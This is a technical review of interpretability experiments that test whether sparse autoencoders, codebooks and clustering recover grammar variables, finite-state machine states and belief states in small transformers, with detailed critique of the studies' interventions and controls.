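On the prompt that needed eight more expressions, the model stopped at the right place even when the latent was held at 0, which removed the latent's signal that one expression was left. It also wrote all eight expressions when the latent was held at v_max, which kept that signal on from the start. So in this model the latent is neither necessary for ending the string correctly nor sufficient to end it early.

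The model must have tracked the count in some other way. The second layer receives only the SAE's reconstruction, so the count must have reached it through other latents rather than through the SAE's error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. Guo and colleagues' interventions leave this error in place, so they don't rule out that it carries the information.

The experiment doesn't show what those other latents contain. Several could be copies of the same counter latent, so that when one is fixed, the others still carry the same information. Or the second layer could recompute the count from something else, such as the three tallies of token types described earlier, without needing a latent for the value 1. Word classes are even easier to recompute, because the class depends only on which of the 60 words the layer has just received, and other latents may identify the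 word.

Simultaneously clamping all the latents that correlate with a variable would test for copies of it. If the output still didn't change, the model would be more likely to be recomputing the variable.

The clamp values probably don't explain the lack of effect. For the adjective latent, they cover its whole normal range, and values too large for the model to handle would probably have damaged the sentences, which stayed intact. But the latent's contribution to the activations could be too small to matter. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a latent can have a correlation of 0.985 with adjectives and still contribute very little. If the residual stream vector has length 10 and the latent at v_max adds a vector of length 0.1, clamping it changes almost nothing. Increasing the clamp well beyond v_max would show whether the latent's direction can affect the output at all.

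The counter latent is also a poor target for this test because the counter's value doesn't affect the next token while it is above 0. Even if the model relied on the counter, turning this latent on need not change its next prediction. The value 1 matters only in combination with the token that follows, because a digit then completes the string. The latent for the last token of an expression would be a better target, since the model has to stop there. If the model used that latent, holding it on should end the string immediately. Menon and colleagues report Expr interventions only for the counter latent.

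Averages over many sentences may also hide effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same intervention can have different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. If clamping the adjective latent made nouns more likely in some places and less likely in others, the overall share of nouns might not change. Comparing the next-token probabilities at each position with and without the clamp would be a more sensitive test.

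The experiments with ordinary SAEs also lack a positive control, meaning an intervention that changes the output as predicted, such as the code swaps on finite-state machines in the next section. Guo and colleagues' gradient formula could supply candidates. Calculating it for all 1,024 latents in a two-layer transformer would take little compute, and one could then clamp the latents with the largest predicted effects and check what they correlate with. The results so far support only the narrow conclusion that a correlation of 0.97 or 0.985 doesn't mean that changing the latent will change the output. They don't establish that the model makes no use of the variable.

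### A loss that rewards predictable effects

Menon and colleagues propose changing how the SAE is trained. They add a term to the usual loss, which they call a causal loss:

L = L_recon + α L_sparse + β L_caus.

The idea comes from work on video, where neighbouring frames share most of their content and so help a network separate the things that change from those that don't. Here pairs of tokens from the same string play the role of neighbouring frames. Let l₁ be the vector of all latent activations at one token, l₂ the vector at another, and g the rest of the computation, from the decoder through the second layer to the logits (the scores that become next-token probabilities). The causal loss for the pair is

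L_caus = ‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)]‖²,

up to a constant factor, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The first term is the output when the latents are a mixture of the two tokens' latents. The bracket is the same mixture of the two separate outputs. Moving the latents halfway from one token to the other should therefore move the output halfway too. Menon and colleagues pair each token with the one in its string that has the nearest latent vector, because they want small changes to have effects.

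If g is linear, the two terms are always equal and the loss is zero, but if g is curved, they differ. For example, with a single latent and g(l) = l², mixing l₁ = 0 and l₂ = 1 equally gives an output of 0.25, while the average of the two outputs is 0.5. For this g, the gap is λ(1 − λ)(l₁ − l₂)², so if l₁ and l₂ are ten times closer, the gap is a hundred times smaller and its square ten thousand times smaller. Pairing nearest neighbours therefore means the loss penalises gentle curves fairly lightly.

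The causal loss penalises effects that are not proportional to the change in the latents. Despite its name, it doesn't penalise a latent for having no effect, so the formula also gives zero if g does not depend on the latents. The reconstruction loss has to ensure that the latents contain what the model needs.

SAEs trained this way had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and clamping them did shift the word classes in the predicted directions. In the main example, Menon and colleagues clamped a single adjective latent. They also clamped sets of latents together, for example 15, 8, 4 or 2 adjective latents, because these SAEs had several latents for each class. For the ordinary SAEs, they report only single clamps. It would be useful to know whether clamping 15 adjective latents in an ordinary SAE also works. If it does, the original problem may have been redundancy among the latents.

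Once clamping clearly changed the word-class shares, the proportion of grammatical sentences fell sharply. Menon and colleagues relate this to the difficulty of separating variables that are correlated in the data, and to similar losses of quality when researchers steer language models. But even a perfect adjective latent would make sentences ungrammatical under this procedure. If every token is marked as an adjective, the model should write one noun after another, and this grammar never allows two nouns in a row. A fairer test would clamp the latent at one position where a noun is allowed, such as after a verb, and check whether a noun follows and the rest of the sentence stays grammatical.

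### Why the loss finds only some variables

The causal-loss SAEs had no latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and none that Menon and colleagues could interpret for Dyck-2 or Expr. They trace this to the structure of the second layer, which (ignoring normalisation) computes

x + attn(x) + MLP(x + attn(x)).

The first x passes straight through, so it is linear. The MLP has one nonlinear step, a GELU, which is a smooth version of the ReLU and is nearly linear for clearly positive inputs. Attention is more strongly nonlinear because its weights come from a softmax and themselves depend on the input. The causal loss should therefore favour decoder directions that act on the output through the MLP over those that change what attention does.

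This suits variables for which the current token is enough to predict what follows. An adjective needs a noun after it wherever it appears, and Menon and colleagues argue that verbs and adverbs also have a fixed next-token distribution. But what can follow a noun or a conjunction depends on earlier tokens, as do the stack in Dyck-2 and the counter in Expr. The model can get information about those earlier tokens only through attention.

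The argument holds exactly for adjectives but only roughly for verbs, because the grammar fixes which classes may follow a verb but not their probabilities. The sentence is less likely to end right after the second of two joined verbs than after a single verb, because two phrases then have to stop growing. Similarly, a closing bracket in Dyck-2 is less likely after two completed groups than after one.

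To check the explanation, Menon and colleagues clamped an adjective latent at its maximum and applied the resulting change to one part of the second layer at a time. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the predictions were from those of the normal run and the fully clamped run.

| Part that receives the change | Divergence from normal run | Divergence from clamped run |
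|---|---|---|
| Direct copy of x | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Attention output | 0.00009 | 1.38 |
| MLP output | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| MLP output, with the change arriving only through attention | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| MLP output, with the change arriving only through x | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

The first three rows support the explanation. Changing the MLP's output alone reproduces nearly the whole effect, and the other two parts contribute almost nothing. But the last two rows, as printed, contradict it. Menon and colleagues say the change should reach the MLP directly through x, but these rows show it arriving through attention. Since they describe the results as what they expected, the labels of these two rows may be swapped. If the labels are correct, the latent acts through attention, the module that the loss was supposed to avoid.

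Reliance on attention doesn't fully explain why Dyck-2 has no causal-loss latents. Attention is nonlinear only in its weights. When these stay fixed, its output is a weighted sum of its inputs and therefore linear. Wen and colleagues showed that even uniform attention can be enough for brackets.

Another reason may be that depth affects the output nonlinearly. In Dyck-2, a string can end at depth 0 but not at depth 1 or 2, so the logit for ending is high at depth 0 and low at the other two. The causal loss would be lower if the logit at depth 1 were halfway between those at depths 0 and 2. A depth latent would therefore have a high causal loss no matter which module read it. The same is true of the Expr counter.

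### Checking a dictionary against a known circuit

In the grammar experiments, nobody knew how the model computed its predictions, so a null result had many possible explanations. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, an ICML 2026 study, avoids this problem by working out the model's circuit before checking SAEs against it. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of what appears to be the same project, gives the details.

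The model has two layers with two attention heads each and no MLPs. It reads five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma, such as "Alice lives-in Paris ,". A query then gives a relation and a first entity, and the model has to supply the second entity. It does this with 100% accuracy on held-out prompts.

In the first layer, one head writes an address at each comma, which records the first entity and the relation. The other head writes the answer, Paris in this example. The address is almost exactly a sum,

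address(E, R) ≈ μ + u_E + v_R,

where μ is the same for all facts, u_E depends on the entity and v_R on the relation. This accounts for 99.8% of the variance between the average addresses of 1,000 entity–relation pairs. The second layer compares the query with the addresses, and in every test prompt its heads matched the query best with the right comma.

The model also uses these addresses. When the experimenters copied the correct address to the comma of a wrong fact and corrupted the original, the model switched to the wrong fact's answer. The average logit difference between the two answers went from 24.46 in favour of the right answer to 24.49 in favour of the wrong one.

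They then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, 8 of them active at a time. In the residual stream, the SAE explained 99.7% of the variance and recovered the answers well, with an average best F1 of 0.958. For the full address, the average best F1 was only 0.195, although a linear probe on the same activations identified it perfectly. The model clearly uses the full address, but the SAE has no good single latent for it. Menon and colleagues found the reverse with grammars, where latents matched a variable but had no effect.

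However, the score of 0.195 is better than it looks, because a dictionary that split the address perfectly could score about as low. The address is a sum of two parts, so a good dictionary should have one latent for each entity and one for each relation, not one for each of the 1,000 pairs. If the pairs come from 100 entities and 10 equally common relations, a perfect latent for Alice fires on every fact about her, and a tenth of those facts concern where she lives. As a detector for "Alice, lives-in", it has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.18.

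When the parts are scored separately at the output of the head that writes the address, the average best F1 is 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations, where a perfect split would give 1. So the SAE fell short, but by much less than the joint score suggests. Allowing 8 active latents for a vector with two varying parts may have contributed to the shortfall. In Bal's toy model, raising k from 4 to 13 cut the share of stored quantities with a matching latent from 100% to 11%, even though the reconstruction improved.

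The interventions in this study changed the address vectors, not SAE latents, so they don't show what clamping an entity latent would do. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* did intervene on a latent, in a toy transformer that copies two tokens in order. The model represents the order by the relative strength of the two tokens, with no separate direction for it. One latent correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. Scaling this latent made the model swap the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active. The effect was large even though the latent's correlation was well below the adjective latent's 0.985.

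## Recovering the states of finite-state machines and hidden Markov models

Clamping a single SAE latent had no visible effect on the grammar models, but a similar intervention worked on a transformer trained on a finite-state machine. Tamkin and colleagues built a different kind of dictionary into the transformer itself. When they replaced the dictionary units for one state with those for another, the model predicted the next digit almost as if the machine were in the other state. However, building in the dictionary changed the model, which then followed the machine's rules much less reliably.

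### A dictionary inside the network

The dictionary is a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. It compares an activation vector a with every code cᵢ by cosine similarity,

sim(a, cᵢ) = a · cᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖),

and replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes. Everything else about a is lost, including its length. For example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) point the same way, so they select the same codes. An SAE latent can take any value from zero upwards, but a code is either on or off. With 10,000 codes and k = 1, a codebook can pass on at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits per token.

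Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs, just before they enter the residual stream, which itself stays continuous. They fine-tuned all of a trained transformer on the usual next-token loss, plus a squared-error term that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace.

### One code for each state

Tamkin and colleagues analysed a model in which every attention head and MLP had a codebook with k = 1. In the last three of the four MLP layers, they found codes that fire on the second digit of a particular state, and others that fire on a particular digit after a particular state. Each of these layers has 128 neurons, while TokFSM has 100 states and 686 state-plus-digit combinations.

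One code, for instance, fires on the 0 of state 40. It must depend on more than the last two digits, because it stays off in an example string where state 44 is followed by state 01, which also puts a 4 right before a 0. The network has therefore learned how the digits pair into states.

Tamkin and colleagues also compared how precisely codes and neurons detect states. For each state code, they found the best neuron, with its threshold set to match the code's recall. The codes had an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best neurons, so the codes separate states that are mixed together in the neurons. But single neurons are a weak baseline when there are more states than neurons, and a linear probe or an SAE on the original network would have been a harder test.

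The match gets worse towards the end of the network. In the last MLP layer, only 247 of the 10,000 codes ever fired, too few for each of the 100 states and 686 combinations to have its own, so many must share a code. Tamkin and colleagues found that combinations that share a code have much more similar next-token distributions than random pairs. They suggest that by this point the network is moving from identifying the state to predicting the next token.

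Some of this sharing does not make prediction any worse. The machine has 1,000 transitions across 686 combinations, so at most 314 combinations can have more than one possible second digit, and at least 372 have exactly one. If only a 4 can follow 1 8 0, for example, the machine is bound for state 04, and the fact that it came from 18 no longer affects what follows. Any other combination that leads only to 04 can share the same code without loss. A score that requires a separate code for each of the 686 combinations would therefore penalise the network for leaving out information that is unnecessary for prediction.

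### Swapping the codes

Tamkin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the codes. They replaced the active code with one that fires for a different state, the target state, and compared the model's next-token distribution with the one for the target state. On average over 500 random state transitions, swapping the codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction almost entirely to the target state. When they swapped the codes for a state plus a digit, the match was nearly exact. Swapping the codes in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, so several MLP layers must hold the state information at once.

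This may partly explain why the grammar clamps failed, since they left any copies of the clamped latent active. At k = 1, a codebook has no other active units.

But the swap is less specific than it looks, because at k = 1 a code is the entire output of an MLP at that position. Swapping the codes in all the MLP layers therefore replaces everything the MLPs contribute there. Swapping complete MLP outputs might work just as well in an ordinary transformer with no dictionary. The experiment does show that one stored vector per layer, the same at every occurrence of a state, is enough to produce the effect.

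### What the codebooks cost

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much the codebooks damage the model by generating strings from it and counting how many of the state transitions the finite-state machine allows.

| Codebooks on | k | Loss | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1.179 | 96.8 |
| Attention | 1 | 1.180 | 96.4 |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 1.269 | 63.7 |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 1.204 | 76.3 |
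| Attention and MLP | 16 | 1.183 | 91.5 |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 1.178 | 95.8 |

The third row is for the model with the state codes. It has learned a good deal about the machine, since jumping to states at random would give valid transitions only 10% of the time, but about a third of its transitions are wrong. These errors are less obvious from the loss, which is only about 0.1 above the minimum. Each step has ten equally likely outcomes and takes two digits, so the minimum is (log 10)/2, or 1.15 per digit, plus about 0.02 for the unpredictable first state.

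Larger values of k restore most of the lost performance, but the precision scores and the swaps are only for k = 1. The same tests would be useful at k = 16, where the model is nearly as good as the original but has to combine codes.

Tamkin and colleagues also froze the transformer and trained only the codebooks, on the attention heads. When they trained the codes only to reconstruct the activations, the closest of their experiments to an SAE, 43.4% of transitions were valid. When they trained the codes to reduce the next-token loss, 58.5% were valid, compared with 96.4% with fine-tuning. So fine-tuning apparently had to rearrange the transformer's activations before a single code could replace them.

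They acknowledge that codebooks explain a new network and not the original one. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) also criticizes codebooks for substantially modifying the architecture and slowing it down. Tamkin and colleagues measured a slowdown of between 35% and 69% in two language models. Training an SAE leaves the transformer unchanged, so if the SAE finds the states, they were already there in a form it could express. The codebook result shows only that a transformer can be trained to store states in a codebook.

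### Reading a state machine off an unchanged transformer

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* tests an SAE on the states of a hidden Markov model. In the revised version, whose design and results replace those of an exploratory first version, Abdullah X trained two-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream on processes with four states and six tokens. All the processes in the main experiment move between states with the same probabilities:

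| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three versions differ in how much the tokens reveal about the hidden state. State 1 emits its most likely token 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one. If a string begins with that token, an ideal observer gives state 1 a probability of 0.83, 0.60 or 0.35, respectively. Each version has five training runs, for a total of 15.

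The method turns activations into states by K-means clustering. K-means looks for K centres such that the points lie as close as possible to their nearest centre, and each point then belongs to the cluster of that centre. Abdullah X set K to 4 and named each cluster after the hidden state it matched best in a set of calibration strings. On fresh strings, every position gets the name of its nearest centre. Counting how these names follow one another gives an estimate of the transition matrix:

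T̂ᵢⱼ = (moves from i to j) / (all moves from i).

The score is the average KL divergence between the rows of the true matrix and the rows of the estimate,

¼ Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ log(Tᵢⱼ / T̂ᵢⱼ).

A perfect estimate scores 0, and one that makes every move equally likely scores 0.367, so results near 0.367 mean the method has found nothing.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
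| The same, through the SAE | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four tokens | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Shuffled state names | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random state names | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The trained transformers do far better than shuffled or random names in the easy version, somewhat better in the medium one and no better in the hard one. A second transition matrix, in which the states tend to cycle, gave the same pattern, with scores of 0.158 (easy), 0.324 (medium) and 0.466 (hard), against 0.408 for random names.

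The SAE makes almost no difference in the easy version and makes things worse in the other two. But these results come from one SAE with a single configuration of 128 latents, at most 16 of them active, and an L1 penalty. It was trained on two passes over 480 strings of 40 tokens, which is fewer than 40,000 training examples counting both passes. The settings mattered a lot on the grammars, so we can learn little about SAEs in general from just one configuration.

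The k-means score also depends on distances across the whole representation, so an SAE could have a good latent for every state and still score badly if its other latents varied a lot for unrelated reasons. Four states don't need superposition in 64 dimensions, so the SAE had little to disentangle. The experiment shows that this SAE didn't make the states easier to cluster, but not whether any of its latents matched a state. The F1 scores from the grammar work would be an easy way to check.

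### An untrained transformer does as well

The third row of the table is a bigger problem for claims of learned structure. In the easy version, clustering a transformer with random weights recovers the transitions about as well as clustering a trained one, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

In the easy version, a network can score well without having learned anything. Suppose we ignore the transformer and assign each position a state based only on its latest token, with the first two tokens standing for state 1, the third for state 2, the fourth for state 3 and the last two for state 4. Given the probabilities of the easy process, this scheme would score about 0.10, slightly better than the trained transformer. A random network still passes the latest token's embedding along its residual stream, so K-means can group positions by token and get close to the right transition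 matrix.

In the medium version, training does help. The trained transformers score 0.221 and the untrained ones 0.271, and the trained one was better in all five pairs (p = 0.009). The SAE scores 0.258, much closer to the untrained score, so by this measure it lost most of what training had added. Abdullah X doesn't report a score for an SAE on the untrained transformers, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from the SAE itself.

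The other control replaces the activations with a record of the last four tokens, and the study's two tests give opposite results for it. When a linear regression had to recover the exact belief state, it did better from the record than from the trained transformer's activations. In the medium version, its KL error was 0.011 with the record and 0.025 with either the trained or the untrained transformer. Recovering beliefs from these activations is therefore no evidence that the transformer learned to compute them.

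On the transition score, however, the record does much worse than even random names, probably because K-means sorts such records partly by where a token stands in them. A token moves from the latest slot to the second at the next step, then to the third, so the record changes cluster even if the state stays the same. The score heavily penalizes the estimate wherever it makes a common transition look rare. The regression shows that the record contained the information, but not in a form that K-means could use. Beating this control therefore provides little evidence about the transformer, and the latest token alone would be a much tougher baseline.

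### Swapping and forcing states

Two interventions test whether the recovered states affect the output. A donor swap replaces the activation at one position with an activation from another string, in either the same recovered state or a different one. If the states are meaningful, a donor in the same state should hardly change the prediction. State forcing replaces the activation at position 12 with the centre of a cluster, and the prediction should then approach the token probabilities of that cluster's state. All the values below are KL divergences, measured from the original prediction for swaps and from the target state's token probabilities for forcing.

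| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, same state | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Swap, different state | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Forcing, no change made | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Forcing, right centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Forcing, wrong centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

Both interventions have the expected effects in the easy and medium versions, but in the hard version the wrong centre works as well as the right one.

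These are weaker causal tests than they seem. The activations are labelled resid_post_1, which in the usual numbering from zero means the output of the second and last layer. If that is right, the prediction at a position depends only on this vector, so replacing it with a donor's activation also replaces the prediction with the donor's. The swap then shows that strings in the same cluster have similar predictions, which one could learn without intervening. To test whether the transformer uses the state in a later computation, one would have to swap activations after the first layer.

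State forcing also has a problem with state 4. The transformer predicts each token before seeing it, so it can only have a belief about where the process will be next, and the transition matrix limits how strong that belief can be. Even an observer who knew that the process had just been in state 4 would give it only a 25% chance of being there again, and from states 2 and 3 the chance is 10%. State 4 can therefore never be the single most likely state. Forcing it means forcing a prediction that is never justified, and the cluster named after it must contain something else, perhaps positions where the observer is unsure.

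In the easy version, the ideal observer's best guess about the current state is right only 56% of the time, so even perfect beliefs might not give a transition score of 0. Running the same clustering on the exact beliefs would show the best attainable score, but the study reports a ceiling only for guessing the state.

### Why the states vanish when tokens reveal little

Abdullah X suggests that in the hard version the transformer has a smoother representation, without four distinct regions. We should expect this even from a perfect predictor. After a first token that favours state 1, the belief that the process will be in state 1 at the next step is 0.61 in the easy version but 0.33 in the hard version, close to the initial 0.25. Most beliefs in the hard version stay near the average, forming a single cloud. K-means always returns the number of clusters specified, so it divides this cloud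 into four. The process still has four states, but the tokens alone don't distinguish them well enough for the states to form groups.

The experiment doesn't show this about transformers, though, because the ones in the hard version had probably learned almost nothing. Training stopped once the loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible, after at least six passes through 1,200 strings. This was a reasonable target for the easy version. In the hard version, even an observer who was told the previous hidden state would improve on the overall token frequencies by only about 0.006 nats, so a model that ignored the context would have met the target. The transformers in the hard version were on average 0.019 nats above the optimum, which means they predicted slightly worse than a fixed table of token frequencies would. It isn't surprising that clustering their activations gave the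 same result as clustering those of an untrained network.

### Controls for a test on hidden states

The hard version shows why the excess loss has to be judged against how much context can reduce the loss. An excess of 0.02 nats is small if context can reduce the loss by 0.2 nats, but disqualifying if it can reduce it by only 0.006. Even a good loss doesn't guarantee that the transformer distinguishes every state. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports on transformers trained on three regular languages, each with a known finite-state machine. On two languages, the models made no errors, and a linear classifier could separate all the machine's states in their activations. On the third, the best model reached 98.3% accuracy, and some states remained mixed together.

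Untrained networks and recent tokens should go through the same pipeline as the trained activations, including the dictionary. Heap and colleagues recommend routine random baselines for language models too. But comparing raw scores between trained and random networks can be misleading. According to *SAEBench* (2025), linear probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model and 84% on a random one. SAEs on the random model did better on a test that removes latents and measures the damage to the probes, but the two scores aren't comparable because the random model's probes were weaker to begin with. Comparing each dictionary with a supervised direction on its own network, as suggested for the grammar models, avoids this problem.

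Comparing a transformer with a random network can't show whether the transformer has learned how states follow each other or only how to recognise them, because the random network has learned neither. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* has a better control. Its hidden variable moves around a ring of eight states. Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea trained one transformer on this text and a second on text where the same states last as long but any of the other seven can come next. On the ring data, a linear probe for the exact belief reached an R² of 0.49 on the first transformer and 0.41 on the second, so most of the score came from recognising the current state. Before the first change of state in each text, where knowing the ring can't help, the two transformers were indistinguishable.

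The same study found that averaging activations by state, as K-means centres do, can mislead. The eight averages lay on a ring in the right order, but this could happen simply because activations shortly after a change may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A direct search still found a ring that accounted for 38% of the variance between the averages. The true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control transformers it ranked somewhere in the middle. An SAE latent that seems to represent a state could also have picked up traces of the previous state, and restricting the test to the first state of each string would reveal this.

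The dictionary needs its own control, such as a dictionary with random directions. If the control matched the machine's states equally well, the match could not be credited to the learned directions. When Korznikov and colleagues used the five most useful latents to classify concepts, their partly random SAEs came within 3–8% of fully trained ones.

Interventions need baselines too, and the supervised direction in the comparison has to be a good one. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how easily it can be a bad one. They fitted an ordinary least-squares probe to the Mess3 transformer of Shai and colleagues. It read the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions had hardly any effect on the output. The weight that such a probe gives to each main direction of variation is

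w = cov / (var + λ/n),

with λ = 0. Here cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, var is its variance and n is the number of examples. Where the activations barely vary, the denominator is tiny, so even a trace of covariance produces a huge weight.

Ridge regression, which sets λ above zero, prevents this. With λ = 0.1, the probe's error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times higher than with least squares, but still only 0.004. The output error after interventions fell from 0.214 to 0.002. An SAE latent that outperformed the least-squares probe in a clamping test would therefore only have beaten a direction that the network hardly uses.

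## Recovering belief states

Belief states have no natural "off" value, so they suit a sparse dictionary less well than the states of a finite-state machine do. Levinson tried to recover them with SAEs, first from a small transformer trained on a known process and then from a large language model, where nobody knows whether belief states exist.

### Why a sparsity limit breaks up a belief

A belief over three states varies in two dimensions because its probabilities add up to 1. The possible beliefs form a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The most natural dictionary has one latent for each corner. Suppose the transformer represents certainty about states A, B and C as three perpendicular unit vectors, and any other belief as the average of these vectors weighted by its probabilities. Three latents whose activations equal the probabilities then reconstruct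 every belief exactly. But all three must be active for every belief inside the triangle, and Mess3's beliefs are always inside it.

After the tokens AB, the belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), and its squared length is 0.355² + 0.593² + 0.052² ≈ 0.480. If the SAE may use only one corner latent, the best choice is B, which leaves a squared error of 0.355² + 0.052² ≈ 0.129, more than a quarter of the squared length. With both A and B, the squared error falls to 0.052² ≈ 0.003.

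An SAE limited to one active latent can reconstruct beliefs more accurately if its latents aren't restricted to the corners of the triangle. A latent that points halfway between A and B leaves an error of only 0.031 for this belief. It would be useless for a belief near C, but other latents can cover that region. With a few dozen directions spread over the triangle, every belief would be within 10° of one of them, and a single latent would leave at most 3% of the squared length unexplained. In this arrangement, called tiling, each latent responds to one region of the triangle.

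An L1 penalty tends to have the same effect. The activations of the corner latents always add up to 1, because they equal the probabilities. A latent that points straight at the belief after AB can reconstruct it with an activation of only √0.480, or 0.69, and so incurs a lower penalty. The two penalties are equal at a corner, and the difference grows as the belief becomes less certain.

Tiling takes dozens of latents to cover a triangle that three could cover, so which arrangement an SAE learns depends on how many latents it has as well as on how many can be active. If the decoder's bias supplies the centre of the triangle, two corner latents are enough to represent any belief. For the belief after AB, for example, the SAE adds 0.303 of the step from the centre to A and 0.541 of the step from the centre to B. A two-dimensional variable needs at least two active latents, so the five beliefs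 of the product process generally need at least ten.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) describes a similar effect in artificial activations built from spheres, doughnuts and other curved shapes. Changing the number of active latents affected whether SAEs tiled a shape, spanned it with a small shared group of latents, or did a mixture of the two.

### When tiling counts as a failure

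*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard. An SAE captures a shape if a fixed group of latents, no more numerous than the dimensions of the space containing the shape, can rebuild every point on it to within a chosen error. Three corner latents meet this standard, but a few dozen tiling latents do not.

However, Bhalla and colleagues don't regard an SAE that fails this test as useless. If its reconstructions are accurate, its latent activations must still contain the shape, and the important question is whether people can use it in that form. The researchers compare tiles to nerve cells that each respond to a limited range of values and give the exact value only in combination.

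When latents tile the belief triangle, the active tile gives the approximate belief, provided we know which latents belong together. If the process is known, we can check each tile's region against the exact beliefs. Two SAEs may divide the triangle differently and both be accurate, so Bhalla and colleagues warn against treating every disagreement between training runs as an error.

A tiled dictionary fails as a list of the hidden states. The number of tiles depends on the SAE's size and sparsity, so finding forty tiles doesn't show that there are three states. Tiles are also awkward for interventions, because changing one tends to push the activations off the shape. In the example above, the three entries of a belief vector add up to 1, and raising any tile's activation makes them add up to more, so the result isn't a belief. Raising a corner latent causes the same problem, but lowering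 the other two corners by the same total easily fixes it.

Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several variables at once make the groups less distinct. Levinson's method groups latents this way, and some of those latents responded to several variables.

### From decoder directions to corners

For the product process, Levinson trained a transformer with three layers, four attention heads, a 128-dimensional residual stream and a context of 16 tokens. Its accuracy was 7.1%, and no predictor could exceed about 11%. With his parameters, a predictor that knew the hidden state of a Mess3 factor would guess its next output correctly at most 77% of the time, and no output of a Bloch Walk has a probability above 0.5. A correct guess has to get all three Mess3 outputs and both Bloch Walk outputs right, so the limit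 is 0.77³ × 0.5². Although Levinson describes the accuracy as far from saturation, the transformer had probably learned much of what there was to learn. He doesn't report how far its loss was from the optimum.

He trained top-k SAEs with 256 latents on each layer, for 13 values of k between 3 and 25. He then had to find out, without using the true beliefs, which latents belonged to the same component.

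For this he used k-subspace clustering (its k is unrelated to top-k), which works like K-means but describes each group by a flat subspace, such as a plane, instead of a centre. The algorithm starts from widely spread decoder directions, assigns every latent's direction to the nearest subspace, refits each subspace to the directions assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Two latents with perpendicular directions can be in the same group if both directions lie close to its subspace. This suits a belief state, because the corners of a triangle and all its tiles lie in one three-dimensional space.

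The next step isolates what a group adds to the residual stream. At each token where at least one latent in the group was active, Levinson set all latents outside the group to zero and ran the decoder. The resulting vectors form a cloud of points.

He then fitted corners to this cloud with AANet, an autoencoder for archetypal analysis, which describes data as mixtures of a few extreme points. AANet's encoder turns each point into K nonnegative weights that add up to 1, called barycentric coordinates, and its decoder rebuilds the point from them. With three corners, (1, 0, 0) is a corner of a triangle and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is its centre. If the corners stand for hidden states, the coordinates are a belief. Both the encoder and the decoder are nonlinear, so AANet can also fit a bent triangle.

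The number of corners in an AANet has to be set before fitting. Levinson fitted AANets with two, three, four and five corners and looked for the elbow, the point after which adding a corner hardly reduces the reconstruction error. For the groups that matched Mess3 factors, the elbow was at three corners.

The elbow at three matches the number of hidden states in Mess3, but any two-dimensional variable should produce the same elbow, however many hidden states there are. This is because a triangle can enclose any flat shape, including the disc of a Bloch Walk, which has no corners. This matters for the language model, where an elbow at three was the main reason to suspect a belief over three states.

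### How well the groups matched the beliefs

The best setting was an SAE with k = 12 on the layer labelled 1, with its latents divided into six groups. Levinson scored each group by fitting a linear regression from it to each component's true belief and testing the fit on held-out data. Five groups each matched a different component, with a mean R² of 0.61, and the sixth matched none.

The table gives the scores, assuming he names the components in the order he lists their parameters. The last column is a baseline that he doesn't report, calculated from those parameters. It is the lowest score possible using only the component's latest output.

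| Component | R² of the matching group | Latest output alone, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3, x = 0.05, α = 0.85 | 0.893 | 0.60 |
| Mess3, x = 0.075, α = 0.90 | 0.719 | 0.72 |
| Mess3, x = 0.10, α = 0.95 | 0.314 | 0.86 |
| Bloch Walk, α = 1.51, β = 3.07 | 0.551 | 0.63 |
| Bloch Walk, α = 1.99, β = 2.51 | 0.577 | 0.95 |

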